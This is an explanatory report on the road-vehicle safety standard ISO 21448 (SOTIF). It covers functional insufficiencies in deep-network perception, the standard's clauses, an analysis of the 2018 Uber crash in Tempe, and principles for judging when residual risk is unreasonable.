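# SOTIF (ISO 21448) and the absence of unreasonable risk: what the standard asks for and why it is hard to show for deep networks

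## What is SOTIF, and why did cars need a second safety standard?

Safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) is the field of road-vehicle safety that deals with cars that cause harm even though nothing in them has broken. This happens either because the designers specified a function badly or because the technology could not cope with a situation on the road. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published the international standard for SOTIF, ISO 21448, in June 2022. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers faults in a car's electronics or software.

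In an example from ISO (2022), a car is on a motorway with automated emergency braking, a system that applies the brakes when its sensors indicate an imminent collision. The system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. ISO does not specify how hard or for how long ("X g for Y seconds"), but braking at half a g for two seconds would slow the car by about 35 km/h, for no reason that the driver behind could see. A mechanic would find nothing to repair, because the camera works, the processor ran its program correctly, and the brakes carried out the command.

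In both standards, a *hazard* is a potential source of harm, and the false braking creates one. Harm occurs only if other conditions are also present, such as a lorry close behind whose driver cannot stop in time. *Risk* combines the probability of harm with its severity, so the same false braking carries little risk on an empty road and much more in dense traffic. Both standards aim for the absence of "unreasonable" risk, meaning risk that society would judge unacceptable, but they do not require zero risk.

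### What ISO 26262 leaves out

ISO 26262 dates from 2011, when it covered passenger cars of up to 3.5 tonnes. The 2018 edition added lorries, buses and motorcycles. The standard is based on a chain of causes from fault to error to failure, as defined in the vocabulary volume of the series, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018). A *fault* is an abnormal condition, such as a corroded contact. It can cause an *error*, a discrepancy between a measured or computed value and the correct one. An error can in turn cause a *failure*, in which a component stops behaving as intended. Some failures are random, such as those caused by hardware wearing out, and engineers can estimate their rates. Others are systematic, such as those caused by a software bug, and happen whenever the same conditions recur.

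Engineers who work to ISO 26262 start from a function, such as braking, and list the ways its malfunction could endanger people. They rate each hazardous event on three scales: how badly it could injure someone, how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction matters, and how easily the driver could prevent the injury. The ratings give an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, from A, the least stringent, to D. A malfunction gets a D if it could kill someone in everyday driving and the driver could do little to prevent it. The level determines which of the standard's requirements apply, and so how strictly the company has to develop and check the parts involved.

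All of this guards against departures from the design. ISO states that the ISO 26262 series "assumes that the intended functionality is safe". That is a fair assumption for airbags and stability control systems, which measure a few physical quantities, such as deceleration or wheel speed, and for which engineers have had decades to settle the right response. It is not fair for a system that has to work out what is on the road from camera images and radar echoes. According to ISO, even in a car without faults, such a system may fail to perceive its surroundings correctly, be disrupted by variations in the sensor signal or the weather, or make decisions that differ from what the people around it expect.

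The gap follows from ISO's definition of "intended behaviour" as whatever the developer regards as nominal, given the inherent limits of the components and the technology. Suppose a detector classifies 999 road signs in 1,000 correctly, and no better detector exists. Under this definition, the error on the thousandth sign and the braking it causes need not count as a malfunction. The usual remedies for malfunction do not help much either. A second processor running the same software on the same image would produce the same wrong answer, so a circuit comparing the two would not detect the error.

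*AV Safety Ventures Beyond ISO 26262* (Yoshida, 2019) reported that the developers of ISO 26262 had themselves begun the second standard. "We don't think ISO 26262 is enough", said Riccardo Mariani, then chief functional safety technologist at the chipmaker Intel. He pointed to "the Uber accident", the 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona.

The need for a separate standard is less obvious. A detector that mistakes signs for vehicles has a design flaw, which sounds like a systematic fault, and ISO 26262 already covers those. The 2011 edition even noted that an incorrect specification is a source of failure. In 2018 ISO dropped that note and tied failure to the manifestation of a fault. ISO concedes that the shortcomings covered by ISO 21448 could be read as systematic faults, but keeps them separate because they need different measures. This is a decent practical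 reason. A programmer who finds a bug can correct the code, but to fix the road-sign problem, someone first has to discover which signs, at what angle and in what light, trigger the braking, and then decide whether to change the sensor, the software or the conditions in which the car may use the function.

The border between the two standards is not always clear. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) sorts problems with outward-facing sensors by their root cause. A light detector that loses sensitivity, or firmware that crashes, falls under ISO 26262. Fog that scatters a laser beam, or dirt on a radar cover, falls under ISO 21448, because the sensor works properly but the surroundings expose its limits. A cracked lens that lets in moisture, which condenses and blurs the image, falls partly under each. A sensor that drifts out of calibration with age may fall under either,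 depending on the company's safety analysis. A carmaker with separate teams for the two standards would benefit from checking that someone is responsible for such cases.

### How an automated car perceives and decides

Engineers commonly divide the work of an automated car into sensing, planning and acting, and ISO 21448 uses the same model. In the sensing step, cameras, radar and sometimes lidar (which measures distance with laser light) produce raw signals, and software turns them into a description of the scene, such as a vehicle 60 metres ahead and a lane marking to the left. In the planning step, software chooses a manoeuvre based on that description. In the acting step, the car steers, accelerates or brakes. In the road sign example, the description was wrong, but planning and acting worked as designed, because braking is the right response to a stationary vehicle in the lane.

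Much of the sensing software in current cars consists of deep neural networks, which are called "deep" because they calculate in many layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers *x* and computes a new list, *h* = *f*(*Wx* + *b*). *W* is a table of weights, *b* is a list of offsets, and *f* is a simple function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. For the first layer, *x* contains the brightness values of the pixels. Each later layer takes the previous layer's output as its input. The weights and offsets are the network's parameters, and a network for camera images has millions of them.

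A training program sets those parameters using a large collection of images that people have labeled, for example by drawing a box around each pedestrian, car and sign. The program runs the network on the images, computes a number (the "loss") that measures how far the output is from the labels, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the loss. It repeats this until the loss stops falling by much. The resulting network finds pedestrians, often very well, but an engineer who opens its file will find the parameters and no written rule for recognizing a pedestrian by legs, height or gait.

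For each object, the trained network typically gives a position, a class such as "vehicle", and a score between 0 and 1. The rest of the system reacts when the score passes a threshold. In the motorway example, a patch of image that contained a sign would have scored too high as a vehicle. Raising the threshold would prevent some false braking but would also make the system miss some real vehicles. Both mistakes can hurt people, so no threshold setting eliminates the problem.

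ISO lists what can go wrong in a fault-free car and adds that these factors are particularly relevant to functions that use machine learning, meaning software whose behaviour comes from training on data. A table in the same introduction assigns the shortcomings of "artificial intelligence-based algorithms" to ISO 21448. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska et al., 2026) compares several standards against five limitations of deep networks in driving. Two of the five are poor generalisation, meaning bad results on inputs unlike the training data, and poor robustness, meaning that small disturbances of the input change the output. In its comparison, ISO 26262 covers none of the five, while ISO 21448 covers both of these and at least one more, though covering a limitation doesn't necessarily mean telling engineers how to solve it.

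How much a sensing error matters depends on whether a human is there to catch it. ISO 21448 adopts the usual six levels of driving automation, which come from SAE, an engineers' association:

| Level | What the system does | What the human does | Where the system works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | None of the driving | Drives | No conditions to set |
| 1, driver assistance | Shares steering and speed control with the driver | Drives with this help and watches the road | Only in specified conditions |
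| 2, partial | Steers and controls the speed | Watches the road throughout and steps in when needed | Only in specified conditions |
| 3, conditional | Also watches the road and responds to it | Stays ready to take over if the system cannot continue | Only in specified conditions |
| 4, high | Drives, and deals with its own breakdowns and limits | Nothing | Only in specified conditions |
| 5, full | The same as at level 4 | Nothing | Everywhere |

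The important step is from level 2 to level 3, where the driver no longer has to watch the road and correct the car's mistakes. From level 3 upward, an automated driving system (ADS), made up of hardware and software, does the whole driving task. If its sensing software misses a cyclist, there may be no one watching the road.

The last column refers to the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the developer has specified that the system works. A level 4 shuttle might have an ODD of one city district, below 50 km/h, without snow. The ODD narrows the safety question, since the developer doesn't have to show that the shuttle can handle an alpine pass. The question is still large, because even one city district in dry weather contains many unusual sights.

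### History and scope of ISO 21448

ISO published the first version, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), in January of that year as a "publicly available specification", a lighter kind of document than a full standard. It was written mainly for emergency braking and driver assistance at levels 1 and 2. Developers could consider it for higher levels, with the warning that additional measures might be necessary. Its introduction already mentioned machine learning, and an annex covered off-line training.

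The full standard replaced it in June 2022. The main changes ISO lists are a scope extended to all levels of driving automation, clearer definitions of how a hazard comes about, and a new clause on the period after customers start using the function. The text also grew from 54 pages to 181, according to ISO's catalogue page for the 2022 edition.

A second edition of ISO 21448 is under way. The *Road vehicles* project entry from DIN, the German standards institute, dates the start of the work to 14 October 2025 and lists ISO's working group on functional safety as responsible. ISO's entry for the new edition, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, shows a working draft under study since 3 July 2026. Committee drafts and ballots are still to come, and the scope in the entry is so far the same as in 2022. ISO 26262 is also getting a new edition, and that work is further along.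 Part 8 of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* went out for a twelve-week ballot on 14 October 2026. According to its scope, it "does not address the nominal performance of E/E systems" (electrical and electronic systems), so there is no sign in that draft that ISO 26262 is about to absorb the subject of ISO 21448.

ISO 21448 applies to functions in series-production road vehicles, except mopeds, where safety depends on understanding the situation correctly and that understanding comes from complex sensors and algorithms. It covers emergency braking and driving automation from level 1 to level 5. It also covers remote operators and back-office systems that can affect the vehicle's decisions in a hazardous way, as well as misuse that a manufacturer could reasonably foresee. ISO gives the example of a driver who falls asleep while using a level 2 motorway assistant that needs constant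 supervision.

ISO 21448 does not cover the faults that ISO 26262 covers, or attacks by hackers, which have their own standard, ISO/SAE 21434. It also excludes deliberate abuse of a function, injuries that the technology inflicts directly, such as eye damage from a lidar beam, and dangers like fire or electric shock unless the intended function itself causes them. The standard also leaves out existing systems, such as airbags and stability control, that have well-established and trusted test methods.

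### Standard and law

ISO standards are voluntary, so a carmaker does not break the law just by ignoring ISO 21448. The standard becomes binding when a law or a contract requires it, such as a contract between a carmaker and a sensor supplier.

Lawmakers have mostly not gone that far, and have tied their rules to the standards more loosely. The UN regulation on automated lane keeping, an early set of international rules for level 3 driving, refers to both ISO 26262 and the 2019 SOTIF specification. Autonomous Vehicle International, a trade magazine, said that the regulation does not explicitly mandate ISO 26262, but advised companies to have their processes audited against it anyway as a way to demonstrate compliance.

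The European Union has also put the idea into law. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of automated driving systems in fully automated vehicles. It defines "functional safety" much as ISO 26262 does. It also defines "operational safety", which is the same concept as SOTIF, as the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies, disturbances such as fog or low sun, and foreseeable misuse, all "without system faults". Manufacturers who want approval must supply documentation that their system is free of unreasonable safety risks.

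Rules of this kind are spreading. In June, UN News (2026) reported on new global regulations that require each manufacturer to run an audited safety management system, monitor its vehicles after deployment, and show that its automated driving system "poses no unreasonable risk".

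## What does ISO 21448 require of functional insufficiencies?

ISO 21448 provides a causal model of how a car without faults can hurt people, which a manufacturer needs in order to show that its system poses no unreasonable risk. The standard then sets out nine clauses of work based on this model. The central term is *functional insufficiency*, which covers two kinds of shortcoming.

### Insufficiencies of specification and of performance

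An *insufficiency of specification* is a specification, possibly incomplete, that contributes to hazardous behaviour when certain conditions arise on the road. In ISO's example, a car with adaptive cruise control may follow the vehicle in front too closely because the specification of the distance between them is incomplete. Another example is an uncommon road sign that the system cannot process because the specification omits it. ISO uses "specification" broadly, to include requirements that a company derives later and keeps in a database under another name.

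A *performance insufficiency* is a technical limitation with the same effect, such as a sensor with too short a range or a computer that is too slow for its task.

The same shortcoming can sometimes be classed as either an insufficiency of specification or a performance insufficiency. ISO lists limited sensor range under performance, while *STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023) treats a detection range poorly chosen for the ODD as an insufficiency of specification. Its example of a performance insufficiency is a detector that finds too few of the obstacles in front of it. The classification therefore depends on whether the engineers required too little or the technology performed too poorly. The distinction is useful mainly because the repairs differ, since a requirement is easy to rewrite on paper but a better detector may not exist.

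ISO defines both kinds of functional insufficiency by their consequences. A detector that misses one parked bicycle in a hundred has a functional insufficiency only if those misses can contribute to hazardous behaviour by the car. Until someone has established that they can, ISO calls the shortcoming a "potential" insufficiency. Either kind can also go unrecognised for years, since the definition doesn't require that anyone know about it.

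### From triggering condition to harm

Conrad and Schildbach (2024), in *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF*, illustrate the model with a car whose front radar has a narrow field of view. The radar detects the vehicle ahead in good time on a straight road, but on a curve, a slower vehicle in the same lane stays outside the field of view for too long, so the car brakes too late and hits it.

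The slower vehicle on the curve is the *triggering condition*, the specific condition of a scenario that sets off the system's reaction. There can be several such conditions, and they can build up gradually. The triggering condition activates the functional insufficiency, here the radar's narrow field of view. The immediate result is an *output insufficiency*, meaning that one element of the system passes a wrong or late output to the others. *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (2024) gives examples such as missed objects, nonexistent "ghost" objects and wrong predictions of where another vehicle will go.

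An output insufficiency, alone or together with others, contributes to *hazardous behaviour* by the whole vehicle, in this case late braking. Late braking creates a *hazard*, the potential for a rear-end collision. A *hazardous event* occurs when the surroundings allow the hazard to do harm, for instance when the vehicle in front is close and much slower. Harm follows unless someone controls the event in time. The driver of the radar car might brake, or the vehicle in front might speed up or change lanes.

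The model leaves out time, which matters for perception software because a detector examines many images a second. Czarnecki and Kuwajima point out that missing an obstacle in a single image may briefly interrupt the braking, and the car can make up for that by braking harder afterwards. If the detector keeps missing the same obstacle during the approach, eventually no amount of braking is enough. They therefore propose describing dangerous errors as patterns, such as the total time during an approach in which the detector fails to report the obstacle. Planning and prediction have no correct answer to measure an error against, but a prediction can still be bad if it excludes a plausible future, such as a car turning at a junction.

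They also sort a scenario's conditions by what each one affects. An obstacle's colour affects the camera image but not the consequences of failing to brake. Road friction affects the consequences but not the image, and the presence of the obstacle affects both. Triggering conditions must be among those that affect the system's inputs. The obstacle's colour therefore matters when an engineer is looking for the cause of a missed detection, but not when estimating how bad a collision would be.

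Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, found that neither ISO 21448 nor ISO 26262 defines "hazardous behaviour", although ISO 21448 uses the term to define hazards, triggering conditions and both kinds of insufficiency. Trying to infer its meaning from those definitions is circular. They propose defining hazards by harm alone, and hazardous behaviour as behaviour of the function, including omissions, that can lead to a hazard. In their example, a car following a truck with plates of ice on its roof cannot properly observe the truck's load, and so does not increase its distance.

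The lack of a definition of "hazardous" usually matters little, since braking for a road sign on a motorway is obviously hazardous. It matters when a company counts hazardous events, because the company must decide where to draw the line between a harmless touch of the brakes and a full stop. ISO 21448 allows the company to set that threshold using physical parameters, but does not supply the values.

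### Combined insufficiencies and misuse

If the narrow radar is the car's only forward sensor, its limitation leads directly to late braking, and ISO calls it a *single-point* functional insufficiency. If the manufacturer adds a camera that covers the curve, the car brakes late only when the camera also misses the slower vehicle, perhaps because of low sun. The radar is unchanged, but its limitation is now a *multiple-point* functional insufficiency, one that leads to hazardous behaviour only in combination with insufficiencies of other elements.

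People can also contribute through *misuse*, which means using the system in a way the manufacturer did not intend. Misuse takes two forms. *Direct misuse* can bring about the hazardous behaviour itself, so ISO 21448 treats it as a potential triggering condition. For example, a driver might switch on a motorway function in a town, where the car then fails to react to a stop sign. This counts as direct misuse whether or not the car can block activation outside its ODD.

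*Indirect misuse* makes hazardous behaviour harder to control or the resulting injuries worse, but does not cause the behaviour. Examples are a driver who falls asleep while using a level 2 assistant and a passenger who unbuckles a seat belt in a moving automated car.

ISO describes a case involving a driver-monitoring camera, in which harm requires three things to coincide. One triggering condition defeats the car's sensing, and the car takes a wrong path. The driver is inattentive and does not correct it. A second triggering condition, such as dark sunglasses, prevents the camera from detecting the inattention. The sensing and the monitoring each have a functional insufficiency. A manufacturer therefore can't excuse the system by blaming the driver. If the misuse was reasonably foreseeable, a system that fails to prevent it, or to detect and mitigate it, has a shortcoming of its own.

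### The four scenario areas

A scenario, in ISO's sense, is a sequence of scenes over a stretch of time, such as approaching a slower vehicle on a curve. ISO 21448 sorts scenarios according to whether they lead to hazardous behaviour in the system under development and whether the developer knows about them. This gives four areas:

| | Known to the developer | Unknown to the developer |
|---|---|---|
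| **Not hazardous** | Analysis or tests have shown that the car copes | The car would cope, but nobody has checked |
| **Hazardous** | The developer can change the system or restrict its use | The developer first has to discover the scenario |

The aim is to shrink both the known and the unknown hazardous areas. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) emphasizes the unknown area, which the developer has to reduce until no unreasonable risk is left.

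When engineers find out about the curve, the scenario moves from unknown to known but remains hazardous. It leaves the hazardous area only when they fit a radar with a wider view, make the car slow down on curves, or stop customers from using the function there. A growing list of known hazardous scenarios can therefore be a good sign during development, provided someone is working through it. Changes can also create new hazardous scenarios. For example, a radar with a wider view may detect more metal at the roadside and cause false braking.

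The standard requires the *residual risk*, the risk that remains after all safety measures, to be acceptable. It does not require zero risk, so neither area has to be empty at the end. For known scenarios, engineers can estimate frequency and consequences case by case. For scenarios nobody has thought of, they have to infer the risk indirectly, for example from how often long test drives still encounter unforeseen scenarios. Most of the difficulty of showing that SOTIF has been achieved comes from this second estimate.

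### Clauses 5 to 8: getting the design right

Clauses 5 to 13 of ISO 21448 set out a process based on the model. Each clause has objectives and a list of "work products", the results that the company has to document. Putze and colleagues found that "shall", which marks a binding requirement in ISO standards, appears only in the clauses' objectives, which are abstract. The rest is guidance, so a company has a lot of freedom in how it works but has to justify its choices.

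**Clause 5** covers specification and design. The company describes what the function is meant to do, and in which ODD and use cases. It also describes the driving policy (the rules for which actions are acceptable) and the system design, including known performance insufficiencies and their countermeasures. It updates these documents with every later change.

**Clause 6** requires the company to identify hazards, evaluate them and set acceptance criteria. At this stage the company considers what the vehicle might do wrong, but not why. Czarnecki and Kuwajima suggest applying guide words such as "no", "more" and "less" to each intended behaviour. For braking, the resulting hazards are no braking when the car needs it, braking too hard and braking too weakly. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) states that the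 analysis explicitly extends beyond the ODD.

The company then uses severity and controllability, both from ISO 26262, only to decide whether each is zero. It can drop a hazardous behaviour if every hazard the behaviour could cause is either harmless or controllable in general. False emergency braking stays in because a rear-end collision is neither harmless nor generally controllable. For the remaining behaviours, the company sets an acceptance criterion, in numbers or words, that represents the absence of unreasonable risk.

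This filter leaves out exposure, the third ISO 26262 scale. Putze and colleagues say that the change could be seen as a regression from ISO 26262 and that ISO gives no general reason for it. Their complaint about controllability is stronger, because a hazard that is "controllable in general" may still leave a small share of cases that nobody controls, which could mean many collisions across a fleet of a million cars. Leaving out exposure is easier to defend, because a company then can't discard a hazard just for being rare. The drawback is that the filter doesn't rank the remaining hazards.

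**Clause 7** requires the company to search systematically for potential functional insufficiencies in sensors, planning algorithms and actuators, for the conditions that could trigger them, and for foreseeable misuse. The company must document what it finds and evaluate how the system responds.

Conrad and Schildbach carried out this search for a motion planner, the software that chooses the car's path. Theirs solves an optimisation problem every 50 milliseconds to plan the next six seconds of driving on a German motorway. They selected ten of ISO's suggested methods of analysis as relevant and applied six. Simply going through the ODD and the use cases turned up several problems:

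- In a traffic jam, the planner made no provision for forming a rescue lane for ambulances.
- It assumed that every vehicle drives forwards, so a reversing or wrong-way vehicle could leave it without any feasible path.
- Where two lanes merge and the right of way is unclear, the car could wait for ever.
- Above a certain speed, the car could not stop within the six seconds that the planner looks ahead, so a stationary queue just beyond that horizon could lead to a collision.

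The last item shows how a number that looks generous can be too small. Stopping from 130 km/h within six seconds takes steady braking at about 6 metres per second squared. That is possible on a dry road but not on an icy one, and the specified ODD included very slippery roads. The engineers could find this limitation by reading the specification and doing some arithmetic. They also simplified the analysis by assuming that the perception software always supplied correct information within stated error limits. Finding such limitations is harder for a learned component because it has no written rules to read.

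Clause 7 ends with a decision on whether the design can achieve SOTIF. Putze and colleagues report that this decision has two conditions. The residual risk must be lower than the acceptance criterion, and there must be no known scenario that could lead to an unreasonable risk for specific road users. Because of the second condition, a low average risk can't make up for a high risk to a minority. If a detector regularly missed people in wheelchairs, for example, the company couldn't offset this by pointing to fewer rear-end collisions.

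**Clause 8** applies if the design fails this test. The company can improve a component, restrict the function, hand control to the driver in certain situations, or act against misuse. For the road-sign problem, it might add a second sensor, or allow hard braking only when radar and camera agree. It then updates the specification and restarts the process at clause 5, because fixing one problem can cause another.

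Often no single company controls the whole design. A supplier may develop a planner or a detector without knowing which cars will use it. ISO 21448 allows this if the supplier documents its assumptions about the rest of the car, along with the insufficiencies and triggering conditions it has found. Conrad and Schildbach explain that the carmaker then has to establish that the assumptions hold in its own vehicle, including, for example, an assumption that no one will fit a roof rack.

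### Clauses 9 to 13: testing, release and operation

**Clause 9** requires a strategy for verification and validation. Verification checks that the system and its parts meet their requirements, and validation checks, with sufficient confidence, that the system will meet the acceptance criteria in use. The company chooses its test methods, explains why they are suitable, and sets the validation targets the results must reach. ISO's example of a target is an endurance run of "Y" hours without hazardous behaviour, where Y is a placeholder for a number the company must derive from its acceptance criterion.

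Putze and colleagues point out that clauses 6, 7 and 9 of ISO 21448 all permit a purely qualitative evaluation of risk, even though the principles the standard names for setting acceptance criteria are mostly quantitative. A company that adopts a limit on injuries per hour of driving must also estimate how often the events in the causal chain occur. Two companies could therefore both follow the standard and produce evidence of very different strength.

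**Clause 10** covers known scenarios. The company tests sensing, planning and actuation separately, then tests the integrated system, and evaluates the residual risk from the known hazardous scenarios. It might run the real software in a simulated environment, or repeatedly drive past a road sign set at the critical angle on a test track.

**Clause 11** deals with unknown hazardous scenarios. The recommended methods include exploring real traffic and testing a fleet over a long period. The required work products are the validation results for these scenarios and an evaluation of the residual risk from them. If a test drive reveals five new hazardous scenarios, the risk evaluation is about those that remain undiscovered.

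If the risk fails the acceptance criteria at any of these steps, the company has to go back to clause 8, change the system and work forward again from the specification. Late failures create a lot of work, because engineers have to redo the analysis for the changed design and decide which of the earlier tests still count.

**Clause 12** covers the release decision. The company reviews the work products from all the previous clauses and produces an argument that it has achieved SOTIF, which is the basis for a release recommendation. The evidence in this argument has to fit together, so a long test drive in dry weather is not much use if the specification includes rain.

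**Clause 13** requires the company to define a process for monitoring the function in the field after sale, including checking whether the estimate of residual risk at release was accurate. If customers' cars reveal a new triggering condition, it goes through the SOTIF process like any other. The release decision is thus provisional, since later evidence may show that a risk once judged acceptable no longer is.

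### The Tempe crash in the terms of the model

The Uber crash that Mariani mentioned shows how the links connect in a real case. It happened in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of 18 March 2018, and involved a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental ADS, with an operator in the driver's seat to supervise. The case illustrates the model but can't be used to judge compliance, because ISO 21448 is for series-production vehicles and its first version appeared ten months after the crash. The facts come from the investigation by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which did not use SOTIF terms, so the sorting below is an interpretation.

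According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. The car was approaching at about 71 km/h. Its radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. It first classified her as a vehicle. Over the next few seconds it alternated several times between "other" and vehicle, then changed to bicycle, "other" and bicycle again.

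These changes were so harmful because the software predicted each object's movement from its previous positions and a likely goal based on its class. Whenever the class changed, the software discarded those positions and treated the woman as a new object. It treated an "other" object as stationary and predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would travel along its lane. So for over four seconds, the software tracked her walking steadily towards the car's path but kept predicting that she would not enter it.

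At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software registered her as partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around her. By 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible. Uber had programmed the software to hold back braking for one second in an emergency while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. After that second, the software still did not brake hard, because Uber had capped braking at 0.71 g and allowed emergency braking only if it could prevent the collision altogether. The software sounded an alert and began to plan a gradual slowdown. The car hit the woman at 63 km/h, and she died at the scene.

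The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone. She looked up about one second before the impact and touched the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before it.

| Link in the model | What happened in Tempe |
|---|---|
| Triggering condition | A person with a bicycle crossed the road away from a crosswalk |
| Performance insufficiency | The software could not reliably recognise her as a pedestrian |
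| Insufficiencies of specification | No provision for jaywalking; loss of previous positions at each change of class; delay and limits on emergency braking |
| Output insufficiency | Unstable classes and wrong predicted paths |
| Hazardous behaviour | The car drove on without braking for her |
| Hazardous event | She was in the car's lane, close ahead |
| Failure of control | The operator was not watching the road |
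| Harm | Her death |

Nothing in this sequence required a fault as ISO 26262 defines it. The ADS reported no sensor or system failures during the trip, and investigators found no mechanical defect that could have contributed. The triggering condition is the least certain entry. The NTSB attributed the misclassification to the general difficulty of identifying objects, so it is unclear whether the bicycle, her angle to the car or something else caused it.

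Uber chose the braking limits deliberately, and introduced the delay because it was worried about false alarms, the same problem as with the road sign on the motorway. Stopping in the roughly 22 metres left at 1.2 seconds would have required about 0.85 g, by a rough calculation that ignores the time brakes take to build up force. Police tests on that road measured the car's average capability at 0.92 g, so the specification ruled out braking that the tyres could just about have delivered.

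The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the ADS as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors. In the causal model, her inattention comes late in the chain. It resembles indirect misuse, because it removed the means of controlling the car's behaviour but did not cause that behaviour. The match is only approximate, since she was an employee whose job was to watch, not a customer. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start a response that would have prevented the crash.

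Uber had also weakened the other protections. About five months earlier, it had gone from two operators per car to one, and supervisors rarely looked at the recordings from the operator-facing camera. It had switched off Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement and cut the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three. Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy, and the standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

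After the crash, Uber made the kind of changes that clause 8 describes. The software now kept an object's previous positions when its class changed, and allowed for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. Uber phased out the braking delay, permitted emergency braking even when it could only reduce the force of a collision, and moved its radars to another frequency so that Volvo's system could stay on. Most of these changes were to rules that people had written, and they would have helped even if the software had still mistaken the pedestrian for a bicycle.

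Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, its operators reported that they occasionally met pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks, and their training covered jaywalkers. In terms of the four areas, a jaywalking pedestrian was a known scenario that Uber had left hazardous, relying on the operator to deal with it. A competent search under clause 7 should have found on paper that the system made no provision for jaywalkers. It would have been much harder to predict that the system would keep changing its classification of one woman with a bicycle until 1.2 seconds before impact.

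## When is a risk unreasonable, and who decides?

ISO defines unreasonable risk as risk that is unacceptable in a certain context according to "valid societal moral concepts". The definition comes from ISO 26262 and sets no numerical threshold. Context matters because society tolerates more risk from an ambulance crossing a red light than from a delivery van doing the same. ISO does not explain whose moral concepts count or how a carmaker could identify them.

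Engineers cannot test a car against a moral concept, so the company has to turn it into an acceptance criterion. Some of ISO's examples are rates derived from traffic statistics, such as one accident per X km. Another is a comparison with something drivers already handle. A lane-keeping assistant sometimes steers when it shouldn't, and the company might limit these interventions so that they push the car no further off course than a gust of side wind. This works because a driver is there to correct the car. For an ADS, the company needs a principle for deciding how much harm is acceptable.

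### Four principles for setting a criterion

Betschinske and colleagues report that ISO 21448 lists four such principles. A company may use others, but the researchers know of only one, "effectively no fleet incidents".

*As low as reasonably practicable* (ALARP) comes from British safety law. It requires a company to keep reducing a risk until the cost of the next measure would be grossly out of proportion to the safety it adds. There is no fixed limit, so a risk that was acceptable last year may become unacceptable when a sensor gets cheaper. The company has to show which further measures are feasible and what they would achieve. One weakness is that the company usually knows the costs better than anyone who might check its calculations.

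*Minimum endogenous mortality* (MEM) comes from railway engineering. It starts from the age group with the lowest death rate, children between about 5 and 15, for whom engineers conventionally assume 2 deaths per 10,000 people a year. A new technical system may add at most a twentieth of that, or 1 in 100,000 a year, to any individual's risk of death, however useful the system is.

The French railways introduced the principle of *globalement au moins aussi bon* (GAMAB), "overall at least as good", and the nearly identical *globalement au moins équivalent* (GAME). Both require a new system to be at least as safe as a comparable existing one. Because the comparison is of overall safety, one danger may grow if others shrink by at least as much. Betschinske and colleagues link GAME to statistics from the target market, and GAMAB to the acceptance criteria of comparable established systems.

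A *positive risk balance* means that the system prevents more harm than it causes, usually in comparison with human drivers. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, trace its influence to a German government ethics commission, which concluded in 2017 that licensing automated vehicles is justifiable only if they promise less harm than human driving. Companies usually express the balance in deaths, but *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) recommends counting major and minor injuries too. It also mentions stricter goals, such as comparing the system only with unimpaired drivers, or requiring no at-fault losses.

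An annex to ISO 21448 works through a criterion for false emergency braking, which Betschinske and colleagues interpret as a positive risk balance. The system must not brake falsely more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. The average distance between those collisions is

*B* = *M* / *A*,

where *M* is the distance that all vehicles drive in a year and *A* is the number of rear-end collisions in that year. In a country with 600 billion km of driving and 200,000 such collisions, *B* is 3 million km, so the system may brake falsely at most once in 3 million km. The company can add a safety factor. It can also correct for collisions in which the driver in front had a good reason to brake.

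The comparison is strict because most false braking doesn't lead to a collision, but it is also lenient because it assumes the system prevents every rear-end collision, which no emergency brake can do. The company must still work out how many test kilometres it needs to show that it meets the limit.

### Four verdicts on one shuttle

The principles can lead to different conclusions about the same vehicle. Suppose a company wants to run 200 driverless shuttles in a city district of 50,000 people. The shuttles would together drive a million hours a year at an average of 30 km/h. The company expects one death per 10 million hours, or one every ten years for this fleet. All the figures are invented except the MEM limit.

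| Principle | What the company compares | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Positive risk balance | Human-driven minibuses on the same streets cause two deaths per 10 million hours | Accept |
| GAMAB | An older driverless shuttle, averaging 10 km/h, causes one death per 20 million hours | Reject |
| MEM | The average resident's added risk is 1 in 500,000 a year, against a limit of 1 in 100,000 | Accept |
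| ALARP | An extra sensor at €2,000 per shuttle would prevent a third of the deaths | Reject until the company fits it |

Whether a risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) depends on how much it is reasonable to spend to prevent a death. The sensors would cost €400,000 for the fleet and prevent, on average, a third of a death over ten years, or €1.2 million per death prevented. If the country's road planners routinely spend €3 million to prevent one death, the company has no good reason to leave them out.

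Two of the other verdicts could easily change. The older shuttle is safer per hour partly because it is slow. The new one is safer per kilometre, with one death in 300 million km against one in 200 million, so GAMAB would accept it if the company measured risk per kilometre. ISO's examples use both hours and kilometres.

The shuttle meets the MEM limit for the average resident, but some people spend far more time near it. If 1,000 street cleaners bear a quarter of the total risk, each faces an added risk of 1 in 40,000 a year, two and a half times the limit.

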